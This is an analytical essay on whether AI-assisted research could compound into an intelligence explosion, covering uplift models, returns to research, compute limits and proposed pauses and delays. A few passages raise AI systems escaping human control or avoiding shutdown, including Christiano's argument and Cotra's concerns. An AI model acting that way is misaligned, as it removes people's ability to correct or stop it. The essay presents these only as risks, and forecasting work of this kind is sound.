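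Kwa considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate for coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree with the modelling. AI also helps with other parts of the job, and if it makes those parts 1.3 times as fast, the uplift from the simple formula rises from 2.8 to 3.2.

An uplift of 2.5 is too small to explain METR's finding, because by Cotra's method it would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Todd had similarly written in the spring that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain Mythos.

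Timing may explain some of the gap, since Kwa's figure is for the second quarter and Cotra's is for October. Code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. If it kept growing by 38% a quarter, it would reach about 15 times the old level in the last quarter of 2026, and the uplift from coding would be almost 4. To bring the total uplift to 6, AI would also have to make researchers 2.3 times as fast at everything else, or four times as fast for a total of 8. A total of 6 is plausible, but 8 is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own account, in which Claude still falls well short of people at choosing goals and human code review has become a bottleneck.

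The acceleration may also have been smaller for much of 2026; dprkay guesses it was about 1.5. If that is right and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the required uplift is about 3, which is close to what Kwa infers from the code.

### If researchers have to wait for chips

In Cotra's formula, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips if they work fast enough. Many researchers doubt that speed could make up for much of the shortage. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that the time experiments take to run would be the main limit on progress, even if AI supplied abundant labour. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute.

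A harsher formula shows how much this could matter. If labour and experiment compute are poor substitutes, one can model software progress as

2 / (1/labour + 1/experiment compute)

with each input measured relative to what it would have been without the acceleration. When both are 1, so is software progress. If labour grows without limit and experiment compute stays at 1, software progress approaches 2 but never reaches it. The 2.8 that METR's main estimate requires is then out of reach for any number of AI researchers, and so is the 2.4 that remains if AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Even the estimate of 1.4 for all developers would take an uplift of 9 instead of 3.

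If METR is right about the size of the acceleration, then either labour can replace chips better than this formula allows or Anthropic's researchers got more chips for their experiments. If the company doubled its experiment compute on top of its usual growth, the uplift needed for METR's main estimate falls from 8 to about 4 in Cotra's formula. In the harsher formula, where no uplift would otherwise be enough, 4.7 would be. Either figure would be much easier to reconcile with the growth in code than an uplift of 8 or 10. Anthropic has not published how much experiment compute it added.

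## Could the speed-up compound into superintelligence within months?

It could, if AI models get better at research faster than useful ideas get harder to find. Published estimates differ on whether that condition holds, and most of them come from older kinds of software. Even a strong feedback loop would first produce better methods for building AI. Those methods would also have to produce systems that outperform people at almost everything besides AI research to reach superintelligence.

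### A doubled pace and a rising pace

If METR is right, Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they used to. At that pace, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace instead doubles each year after the first, those three years will bring two, four and then eight years' worth, or 14 in all. An intelligence explosion needs the pace to keep rising much faster than that.

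The rise would come from a feedback loop in which better models do more research, the research finds better training methods, and those methods produce better models. Cotra calculates that Anthropic needs increasing help from AI just to hold its new pace, so if the pace is holding, some feedback is already happening. The loop still depends on human staff. Once AI can do all the research, the pace of research will depend mainly on how many AI researchers a company's chips can run and how well they work.

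Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains why the number of AI copies could be very large. Training a frontier model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. In early 2025, a company with enough chips to train such a model could probably use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies afterwards, and Forethought expected this to rise to many millions within a few years.

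However, the first models to match human researchers might be expensive to run. If a model has to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies do only as much work as a few thousand experts. The AI workforce could therefore be no more productive than the human one when research is first fully automated, then pull ahead as it became cheaper to run.

### A simple model of the loop

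Forethought illustrates the loop with AI researchers that write papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs write them in a month and a half. Progress keeps getting faster as long as each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes three months and the third four and a half, so progress slows down. Progress speeds up when the factor is below two and slows down when it is above two, because the number of AI researchers doubles each time.

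The general version has two formulas:

A = R^r

rate of research is proportional to A^α

A is software efficiency, meaning how much work AI researchers can do on a fixed set of chips. R is all the research that people and machines have done so far. The return to research, r, is the number of times A doubles each time R doubles. The exponent α (alpha) is 1 if twice as much AI labour produces twice as much research. It is below 1 if a fixed supply of chips for experiments limits what the AI researchers can do.

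To double A, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Over the same doubling, the rate of research goes up by a factor of 2^α. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r − α)

times as long as the last. Doublings get shorter only if α × r is greater than 1.

The table works through four cases in which the first doubling takes two months.

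| r | α | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 2.0, 1.4, 1.0, 0.7 | Explosion, with a limit near 7 months |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.89 | 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 | Explosion, with a limit near 18 months |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.35 | 2.0, 2.7, 3.6, 4.9 | Growth slows |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.26 | 2.0, 2.5, 3.2, 4.0 | Growth slows |

The two-month starting point is only an illustration. Forethought's rough estimate is a month or two shortly after full automation, compared with about six months when people did the research. Starting from one month would halve every time in the table.

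In the first two rows the doublings shrink so quickly that any number of them would take no more than 7 months in the first row and 18 in the second. No real technology can improve without limit, so the formula must fail before then. It implies that progress would keep speeding up until something outside the formula stopped it. One possible stopping point is the limit on what any software can do with a given set of chips, where r has to fall to zero. Forethought sees no good reason to expect that limit just above human level, since humans were the first species on Earth clever enough to do science and are probably not the cleverest possible.

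Progress that slows down can still be fast for a while. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, making software 32 times as efficient in 300 days. By Forethought's very rough comparison, that is about as much as the leading models were improving each year from better software and more hardware combined. So even if the loop fails, AI could improve for another year at about that pace, starting from AI that can already do all of AI research.

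### How large are the returns to research?

Researchers can estimate r from the past by comparing how fast software improved with how fast cumulative research effort grew. If efficiency doubled three times while cumulative research effort doubled twice, r is 1.5. This method works even though people, rather than AI, did the research.

Forethought's best data came from Epoch AI's study of image recognition between 2012 and 2022. The computation needed to train a program to a fixed accuracy halved about every nine months. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. It did similar work on four other kinds of software. The last row of the table below is Forethought's own rough calculation.

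| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of training data needed) | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

For the last row, Forethought took the median rate at which algorithms for large problems have improved, 28% a year, and divided it by the growth rate of the programming workforce, about 7% a year. It warns that this result is especially uncertain. The other rows have weaknesses too. The number of researchers is a poor measure of effort if their average quality changed, and none of these programs is a language model. Forethought mentions a preliminary analysis by Epoch that found r for language models to be at least as high as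 for image recognition.

Forethought then adjusts the numbers by judgement. Training efficiency excludes gains from fine-tuning and from the tools developers build around a model. These gains multiply with the others and might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities, as opposed to more efficient versions of old ones, might add another factor of two. That gives a range of about 1–4. But researchers also got more computing power every year throughout the historical data, so the estimates include some progress that came from computing power rather than from research. Forethought therefore lowers the range to 0.5–2 for a loop that runs on fixed hardware.

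The geometric midpoint of that range is exactly 1, the dividing line between an explosion and a slowdown when α is 1. Forethought still thinks an explosion on fixed hardware is at least decently likely. But the adjustments are about as large as the numbers they adjust, so someone with slightly different instincts could reach the opposite view from the same data.

The companies must have better data. Calculating r for a leading developer today requires knowing its algorithmic progress and its research effort, and Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, among other things, from METR's report.

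The model can also be used to check Christiano's claim that six months of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than all the years since the Transformer. Epoch estimated that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that rate has continued, efficiency has doubled about 14 times since the Transformer appeared in 2017. Fitting 14 doublings into six months with α at 1 requires an r of about 2.4 if the first doubling takes two months, or about 1.3 if it takes one. The first value is a little above Forethought's range for fixed hardware, and the second is well inside it. Six months is therefore possible on these numbers, but only with a fast start, high returns, or both.

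### Is the pace still rising?

Cotra considered whether the acceleration METR found could compound. If it does, a researcher who can now do in about a month what used to take a year would soon need even less time, because the models that help would keep improving. Under that condition, what Cotra calls the "naive" extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, much sooner than most outside researchers had projected.

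The staff polls at Anthropic, though weak evidence, illustrate such an extrapolation. The reported labour uplift rose from 4 in March to 12 in October. If it kept tripling every seven months, it would reach about 36 in May 2027 and about 90 in November. By Cotra's formulas, overall progress would then be about 3.5 times as fast as the old pace in May and more than five times as fast in November, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. The year as a whole would bring between three and four years' worth of progress.

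Whether that is enough depends on how far away superintelligence is, which nobody has a good way to measure. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) imagines AI that is good at machine learning research making as much progress in one year as was made in the roughly six years from GPT-3 to GPT-6. Patel expects the resulting systems to be about as generally capable as people and on track to overtake them at everything soon afterwards. By that estimate, reaching superintelligence within a year would take a steeper rise than the polls imply.

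Other evidence also suggests that AI's share of the research is growing. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude could plausibly be close to full automation by the end of 2027. But the rise to 26% is weak evidence about the last stretch, which is likely to include the work that is hardest for AI.

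Lorica reports that METR looked for bottlenecks and found no obvious one that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, METR also found no strong diminishing returns. These findings count against the idea that Anthropic has already had all the benefit it will get from coding agents. It is hard to judge how strongly, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

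METR's finding also concerns a company that keeps buying chips, so METR could not have observed what happens when AI labour multiplies and the hardware stays the same. A shortage of compute for experiments might have little effect when research goes twice as fast but a severe effect when research goes ten times as fast. The finding therefore makes a third or fourth doubling of the pace more plausible, but it gives little support to the part of Christiano's scenario in which years of progress fit into months.

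### Can research speed up without more chips?

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, put this question to Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil called it his main disagreement with both Kokotajlo and Christiano. An explosion within months would have to work with a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. The AIs doing the research would have to use that compute so much more efficiently that the feedback loop continued through many orders of magnitude. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

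Greenblatt's formula gives labour an exponent of 0.55. If the number of chips stays the same, α equals that exponent, and doublings get shorter only if r is above about 1.8. Even with an r of 2, each doubling would take 97% as long as the last. If the first doubling took two months, the limit would be almost five years away instead of seven months.

Multiplying this α by the earlier r range of 1 to 4 gives an α × r between 0.55 and 2.2. Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 already allows for fixed hardware, so combining it with this α would count that limit twice. With an α of 1 instead, the lower range gives an α × r between 0.5 and 2. The two methods give nearly the same answer, and the dividing line of 1 is well inside both ranges. If labour and chips are worse substitutes than Greenblatt assumes, as in the harsher formula where unlimited labour can only double the pace, α shrinks as the AI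 workforce grows and the loop soon stalls.

The most important of Forethought's several replies is that better algorithms also reduce the computation that experiments need. If new methods make it possible to train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop can run experiments on models of that quality. Suppose every doubling of software efficiency also halves the computation an experiment needs. The same chips can then run twice as many experiments, so both inputs in Greenblatt's formula double together and α is back at 1.

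This works for experiments on a model of a given quality, but less well for experiments on a model of a given size. Some problems only appear at full size, as Moonshot found with Muon. More efficient training doesn't allow more tests of that kind, since a run that occupies a tenth of the company's chips for a week still does so. If Greenblatt's exponents are right, α on fixed hardware is therefore probably between 0.55 and 1, and its exact value depends on how often researchers need the large runs.

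AI systems doing research could try to get by with fewer experiments. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute, and AI might learn to extrapolate better than people do. It could also look for bugs before a run starts, choose the most informative experiments, and watch every run so that it could stop once the answer was clear. It could turn to improvements that need little computation, such as better prompts and better tools for an existing model. Forethought suggests that the field might move away from training altogether, toward systems that AI designs explicitly. Nobody has made that approach work for anything like a modern language model, so it deserves little weight.

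Some historical evidence suggests that a shortage of good thinking has delayed progress. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. According to Patel, many researchers had already identified attention, its core mechanism, as a way to train on longer texts and do more of the work in parallel. A large population of AI researchers that connects such ideas quickly could find the next such invention sooner. But this is one expert's view of one invention, and two years is short compared with the decade of progress Christiano has in mind.

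Fixed hardware might also make ideas run out sooner than the historical data suggest. For decades, researchers have had new, larger machines every year. Each increase in scale brought new easy discoveries, and some methods were only worth inventing once the larger machines existed. Forethought acknowledges that an explosion on fixed chips would not get easy discoveries from this source, and treats the question as open. Someone could investigate it by checking which past advances people could have found on older hardware.

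Companies will keep adding chips, but this makes little difference within months. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year. By Greenblatt's exponents, that growth alone would make software progress about 1.3 times as fast after six months and 1.6 times as fast after a year. The effect is larger over longer periods: if compute grew eightfold in two years while AI made researchers 3.5 times as fast, software progress would be about five times as fast. So even if the feedback loop is too weak to cause an intelligence explosion, more compute and AI assistance together could still speed up research a great deal over several years.

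### Training runs take months

If each generation of AI researchers requires a full training run, the length of those runs limits how quickly one generation can follow another. With two-month runs, a six-month intelligence explosion could include at most three generations.

A company can keep making discoveries during a training run and use them all in the next one. But until the run ends, the AI researchers making those discoveries are still the previous generation. In the model's first case, with r at 2, the first four doublings take about five months, and a company might manage those with two or three ordinary training runs. The next ten take only seven weeks in total, so most of the progress in that scenario happens faster than today's way of training models could deliver.

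Forethought replies that companies choose how long a training run lasts by weighing a better model against an earlier one. In an intelligence explosion, a company would want the model sooner because it would be out of date so quickly. Suppose better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. The company could use a factor of 3 to cut a run from two months to about 20 days, and the remaining factor of 10 to make a better model. If every run is somewhat shorter than the last, the delays can shrink toward zero. However, about a third of the efficiency gain in this example, measured in doublings, goes into shortening the run instead of improving the model.

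Companies can also improve an existing model by training it further with reinforcement learning or giving it better tools. These changes may take days or weeks, and much of the progress since 2024 came from them. Forethought concludes that training time would delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. That seems right, but Christiano forecasts superintelligence within months, and a delay of a few months per model generation would be enough to make it arrive later than he forecasts.

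### Data, measurements and the last human tasks

Another objection is that AI companies learn much of what they know from human experts, such as the doctors and lawyers who write and grade training tasks. AI that can only do machine learning can't replace them, so progress outside machine learning would still be limited by the pace of human experts.

Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, tested part of this. They compared pretraining datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026 to find out which had contributed more to the improvement. Patel reports that data contributed more. The data had improved mainly because people had found better ways to filter text and generate synthetic text. Machine learning researchers can do that work without expertise in medicine or law, so AI could take it over.

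The study covers only public datasets and pretraining. Experts mostly contribute later, when companies train models for professional work, and the study doesn't measure how much they matter there. It therefore answers the objection only for pretraining, the stage where experts are needed least.

Cindy Wu argued to Patel on the social network X that before researchers can improve a number, they have to define it so that a higher score really means a better system. Wu thinks turning vague goals into measurable ones is most of the work of building general AI. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model that knows only what people knew in 1700 can work out general relativity.

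The record of the past few years favours Wu more than Patel allows. OpenAI's pretraining loss did not capture most of what improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Models also lacked the skill of defining what to measure when they had to design evaluations in METR's November tests. Patel's point that good algorithms tend to be general is stronger. Researchers invented the Transformer for translation, but it also works for nearly every kind of text and for images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the same models then became useful in many other fields.

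Any task that people still have to do limits how fast research can go. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people take as long as ever over the other 10%, research can only go ten times as fast. If people keep 1%, the limit is a hundred times. Forethought notes that staff could spend all their time on whatever AI can't do, so nearly complete automation would still speed research up considerably. But it can't sustain an explosion, because better models don't reduce a fixed amount of human work. This is why Christiano counts his six months from the point where AI can do everything.

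Companies may keep people in some of the remaining steps by choice. A company whose AI could approve large training runs might still want a person to decide, but it could drop that rule overnight under competitive pressure. Because an apparently hard bottleneck could disappear within a week, it is difficult to predict the start of an intelligence explosion from measurements of how much work AI does.

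### From better algorithms to superintelligence

If the loop runs as Christiano describes and AI research makes a decade of progress in six months, the result would certainly be a much better way to turn computation into trained models, but those models might not be superintelligent. Patel separates the two outcomes. Patel thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months, but allows until 2030 for AI that matches the best experts in every field.

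Patel points out that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do a video editor's job. Patel responds by comparing it with GPT-3, which was worse at practically everything. Abilities that companies never specifically trained for improved along with the ones they did. If the next jump is as large, video editing should improve too, even if mathematics and coding remain further ahead.

If an intelligence explosion took only months, models would not have time to gather years of experience in factories, hospitals or parliaments. They would have to learn mostly from what a data centre can supply, such as text, code, simulated environments and each other's work. In a conversation with Patel, Christiano argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. They then discussed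 the sim-to-real gap. For example, a robot that walks perfectly in a simulator may fall over on a real floor, because no simulator gets every detail of friction and weight right.

Christiano does not need the simulations to be perfect because he thinks "Superintelligence will be good at learning from real-world experience", as this part of the interview is titled. A person who moves to a foreign city makes mistakes for a few weeks and then copes without having rehearsed for that city, because people are good at learning. A model could practise the same skill in a data centre by facing thousands of different, unfamiliar environments and being rewarded for adapting quickly. It would enter the real world without knowing many details but could learn them quickly, and millions of copies could share what each one learned.

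Today's models learn from experience much less efficiently than people do, so this ability would have to come from the explosion. Kokotajlo told Patel that such weaknesses should disappear relatively quickly once AI research is fully automated. That is plausible, since a great many AI researchers would be working on learning efficiency, and they could check their progress with a test such as mastering an unseen video game. Even Erdil, who doubts the explosion, expects that within a year AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the online games store, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

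However fast a system learns, it has to wait for the outcome of a drug trial, a harvest or a construction project before it can learn from it. If superintelligence means being much better than people at almost everything, including work of this kind, months look very short. Christiano's warning to Patel's listeners doesn't require superintelligence in that sense, because a system that far surpassed people at software, planning and persuasion could be beyond their control before it had learned work such as farming.

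People could measure in advance how well skills carry over from simulation to the world, but they have few good ways of doing so. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra asks how far training on games, simulated environments and a company's internal tasks helps a model with messier jobs such as booking flights. Cotra worries more about a model's ability to make money, survive without help and avoid being shut down. Testing for transfer requires knowing what a model has already practised, and the companies don't publish that, so an outsider who sees a model succeed at a seemingly new task can't tell whether the model had practised it.

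## What could slow AI development, and how soon?

Shortages of electricity, chips and money will probably slow the growth of computing power before 2030, but they are unlikely to stop a surge in AI progress within the next year. Developers could prevent such a surge by choosing to slow down, as Christiano wants them to. But according to one model, the delay that Anthropic announced in November would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

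### The extrapolation from 2018

Christiano told his Toronto audience that there is "really no evidence" of a slowdown in the next four years, and that ten more years of progress are reasonably likely. BetaKit reports that he also used the progress since 2018 as a guide to where AI could be in four years. That forecast assumes only that progress continues at the same average rate, so it doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement.

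Four more years at that rate would add half as much progress as the last eight. If the trend is steady, the AI of late 2030 would be about as far ahead of today's models as today's models are ahead of the first ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022 and which often got simple arithmetic wrong.

Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency doubles every eight months. At those rates, compute would grow 81-fold and efficiency 64-fold over four years, making effective compute about 5,000 times as large.

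Time horizons give a less certain answer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If a model can do a week's work today, models in late 2030 could do a little over two years' work at that rate, or about 200 years' work at the recent rate of doubling every 3.6 months.

AI that can do two years of a specialist's work without help might not be much better than people at almost everything, but it would be close enough to make superintelligence in the early 2030s plausible. Someone who doubts that AI can cause an intelligence explosion may therefore disagree with Christiano mainly about whether superintelligence is one year away or several.

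### Computing power and electricity

The steady trend assumes that companies' chip purchases keep growing as fast as before, but that growth has already slowed. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold.

Electricity makes even 2.5-fold growth hard to sustain. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, 2026). In November the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase. AI's share of that increase is roughly what 47 sites the size of Colossus 2, the largest AI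 data centre operating in September 2026, would use if they ran all year.

Suppose AI used a quarter of the electricity data centres consumed in 2025, its computing power grows 2.5-fold a year until 2030, and chips keep getting about 40% more efficient each year, the rate Epoch AI has estimated for leading chips. AI would then need about 2,200 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than twice what the IEA expects all data centres to use. Even if AI's share in 2025 was only an eighth, it would need about 1,100, still more than the IEA's projection. Either that projection is much too low, chips must improve much faster, or the growth in computing power will slow within Christiano's four years.

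According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the agency also said construction is being held back by delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory in a single unit. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and developers won't build all of them.

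If computing power grew more slowly, AI progress would slow by a smaller proportion. If AI's electricity use grows only as the IEA projects, the same assumptions give growth in computing power of about 1.9-fold a year. With efficiency still doubling every eight months, effective compute would grow a little over fivefold a year instead of sevenfold, which is about 14% slower on a log scale. The true effect would be larger, because researchers would also have fewer chips for experiments, but progress would still be fast.

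The past three years support this. Growth in chip sales fell by more than half after 2023, while progress sped up according to METR's estimate for Anthropic. Christiano's claim is therefore easier to defend as a claim about what AI can do. It is too strong if it covers the supply of chips and power, where there is good evidence of a coming slowdown.

### Borrowing and the fall in AI shares

Companies have kept computing power growing largely by spending more. Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, double the figure a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If its revenue doubled every year for four more years, it would reach about $7.4 trillion a year, nearly a quarter of what the US economy produces today. Spending could grow that much only if AI made the economy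 far larger or took over a large part of it.

Some of the money is borrowed. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion in bonds this year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a customer that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. If one of these companies runs into trouble, the others can lose both an investment and a buyer.

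An index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Nvidia's sales show that the fall had not yet reduced chip purchases. Lower share prices can affect construction later, because a company has to sell a larger stake in itself to raise the same amount, and lenders may ask for higher interest.

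Finance can change within weeks, whereas power stations and chip factories take years to build. But even after a crash, the existing chips would keep running, because a company that failed would probably sell its data centres to someone who could still use them. A crash would mostly affect new construction, and most of the data centres that lost their funding this winter would not have opened until 2028 or later.

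### Why these limits matter less within a year

Packaging, memory and grid connections already limit how many chips companies can switch on in 2027. These limits slow growth, but they don't reduce the number of chips a company already has. Total electricity and total spending become serious limits only after several more years of growth.

An intelligence explosion within months would mostly run on chips that companies already have, even if a shortage of compute for experiments slowed it. A leading company could ease that shortage by moving chips from serving customers to research, though it would lose some revenue. The existing supply has also grown a lot. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates how much work AI agents could do on all the chips sold so far, and finds that most of the increase in that capacity came from newer chips.

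The physical and financial limits are therefore weak evidence for or against Christiano's one-year forecast. They matter more to a forecast of continued progress without an intelligence explosion, which depends on adding more chips for years.

### Christiano's proposed pause

Christiano recommends that AI developers stop improving their training algorithms, for both pretraining and reinforcement learning, until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He also predicts that nothing will force a slowdown soon, but someone could accept either the recommendation or the prediction without the other.

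His reason is that weak security could make it impossible to slow down later. If a company found its models getting out of control in the middle of an intelligence explosion, it would want to stop and fix the problem. But if another country had stolen the models or the methods behind them, that country could continue, and the company would be under great pressure to do the same. Patel summarises the danger as China stealing superintelligence in the middle of the explosion.

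Christiano told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin, they reached the chat service Slack or OpenAI's shared code, and could have extracted most of the work on algorithms. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) describes how the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts, and left a harmless proposed change to the company's code as proof. A government's hackers could almost certainly do what this startup did.

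Algorithms are also harder to protect than chips or models. A thief can't copy a data centre, and a large model is such a big file that a company has some chance of noticing its transfer. But the central idea of a new training method may fit on a page. Christiano pointed out that such ideas spread even without theft, for instance when researchers change jobs. A company's rivals may therefore soon benefit from each improvement it makes.

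Christiano estimates that fixing security would take months at least, and possibly six to 12. That could take up most of the year in which he sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence. The one-in-three estimate assumes that developers don't slow down, so a pause would not prove it wrong.

AI would still improve during the pause, since companies could train larger models with their existing methods. Cotra calculated that software accounted for between half and two thirds of Anthropic's earlier growth in effective compute. Without any new algorithms, progress would fall to between a third and a half of that earlier pace. If Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast, that would be between a sixth and a quarter of today's pace.

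The main difficulty is that a pause as long as Christiano considers necessary could use up the whole American lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Christiano answers that a lead others can steal offers little protection, and Harjas makes the same argument. This is convincing for methods and models, but a thief would still need chips to use them. If China has far fewer chips than the US, it could run fewer copies of a stolen AI researcher, and the US would keep some of its advantage.

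Christiano admits that few people share his view. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but he didn't say what anyone at either company thinks. Mowshowitz summarises the recommendation more broadly, as a pause until both security and alignment are ready. That pause could last much longer, because nobody knows how long alignment will take.

### One company pausing alone

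A company could also stop without waiting for an agreement. In his September statement, Christiano wrote that developers can do a lot on their own to improve the situation, including slowing down as necessary. He saw this as a way to prepare for stronger coordination, and thought reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require both domestic and international coordination.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) describes how a company might pause alone. A leading company would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It would move the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and would resume the work if other companies didn't follow. Irving was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued against unilateral pauses.

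Such a company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is far easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals. This would help with Christiano's proposal, because an outsider may struggle to tell a better training algorithm from a routine bug fix. The condition for resuming is harder to apply. Irving notes that companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing, and a paused company would have little evidence of any other kind.

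### Anthropic's six-week delay

Two weeks after Patel published the interview, Anthropic announced a much smaller step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he believes the industry needs to slow down enough to steer safely. He had already called for a slower pace in a September essay.

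Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted time to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

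Commenters on StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how much Anthropic is giving up by delaying. One asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its chips for the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what Anthropic had planned for November.

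The delay probably does little to slow AI progress, even if it was a real sacrifice. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. A training run that starts six weeks late can use six more weeks of discoveries, so the resulting model makes up most of the lost time.

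This supports the part of Christiano's proposal that would stop work on algorithms, which Anthropic's delay barely affects. Anthropic used the six-week delay partly for security, as he wanted, but he thinks a full fix might take six to 12 months.

Amodei also proposed a legal "waiting period" of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. A waiting period directly slows the feedback loop, because each generation of AI must wait before it can help build the next, and the delays add up. The AI Futures Project modelled both versions. The table gives its median results, which are very uncertain.

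| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

The first row assumes that Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. The second generously assumes that the longer rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A two-month delay would matter for a forecast as short as Christiano's, which needs full automation by about May 2027, but would hardly matter for someone who expects automation in 2029.

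### Antitrust law and China

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown could look like one. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

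Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to a company that stops alone, and companies could follow a limit Congress set on the pace of development without agreeing among themselves. A pause that ends unless rivals join is harder to classify, because a court might see the condition as an invitation to agree.

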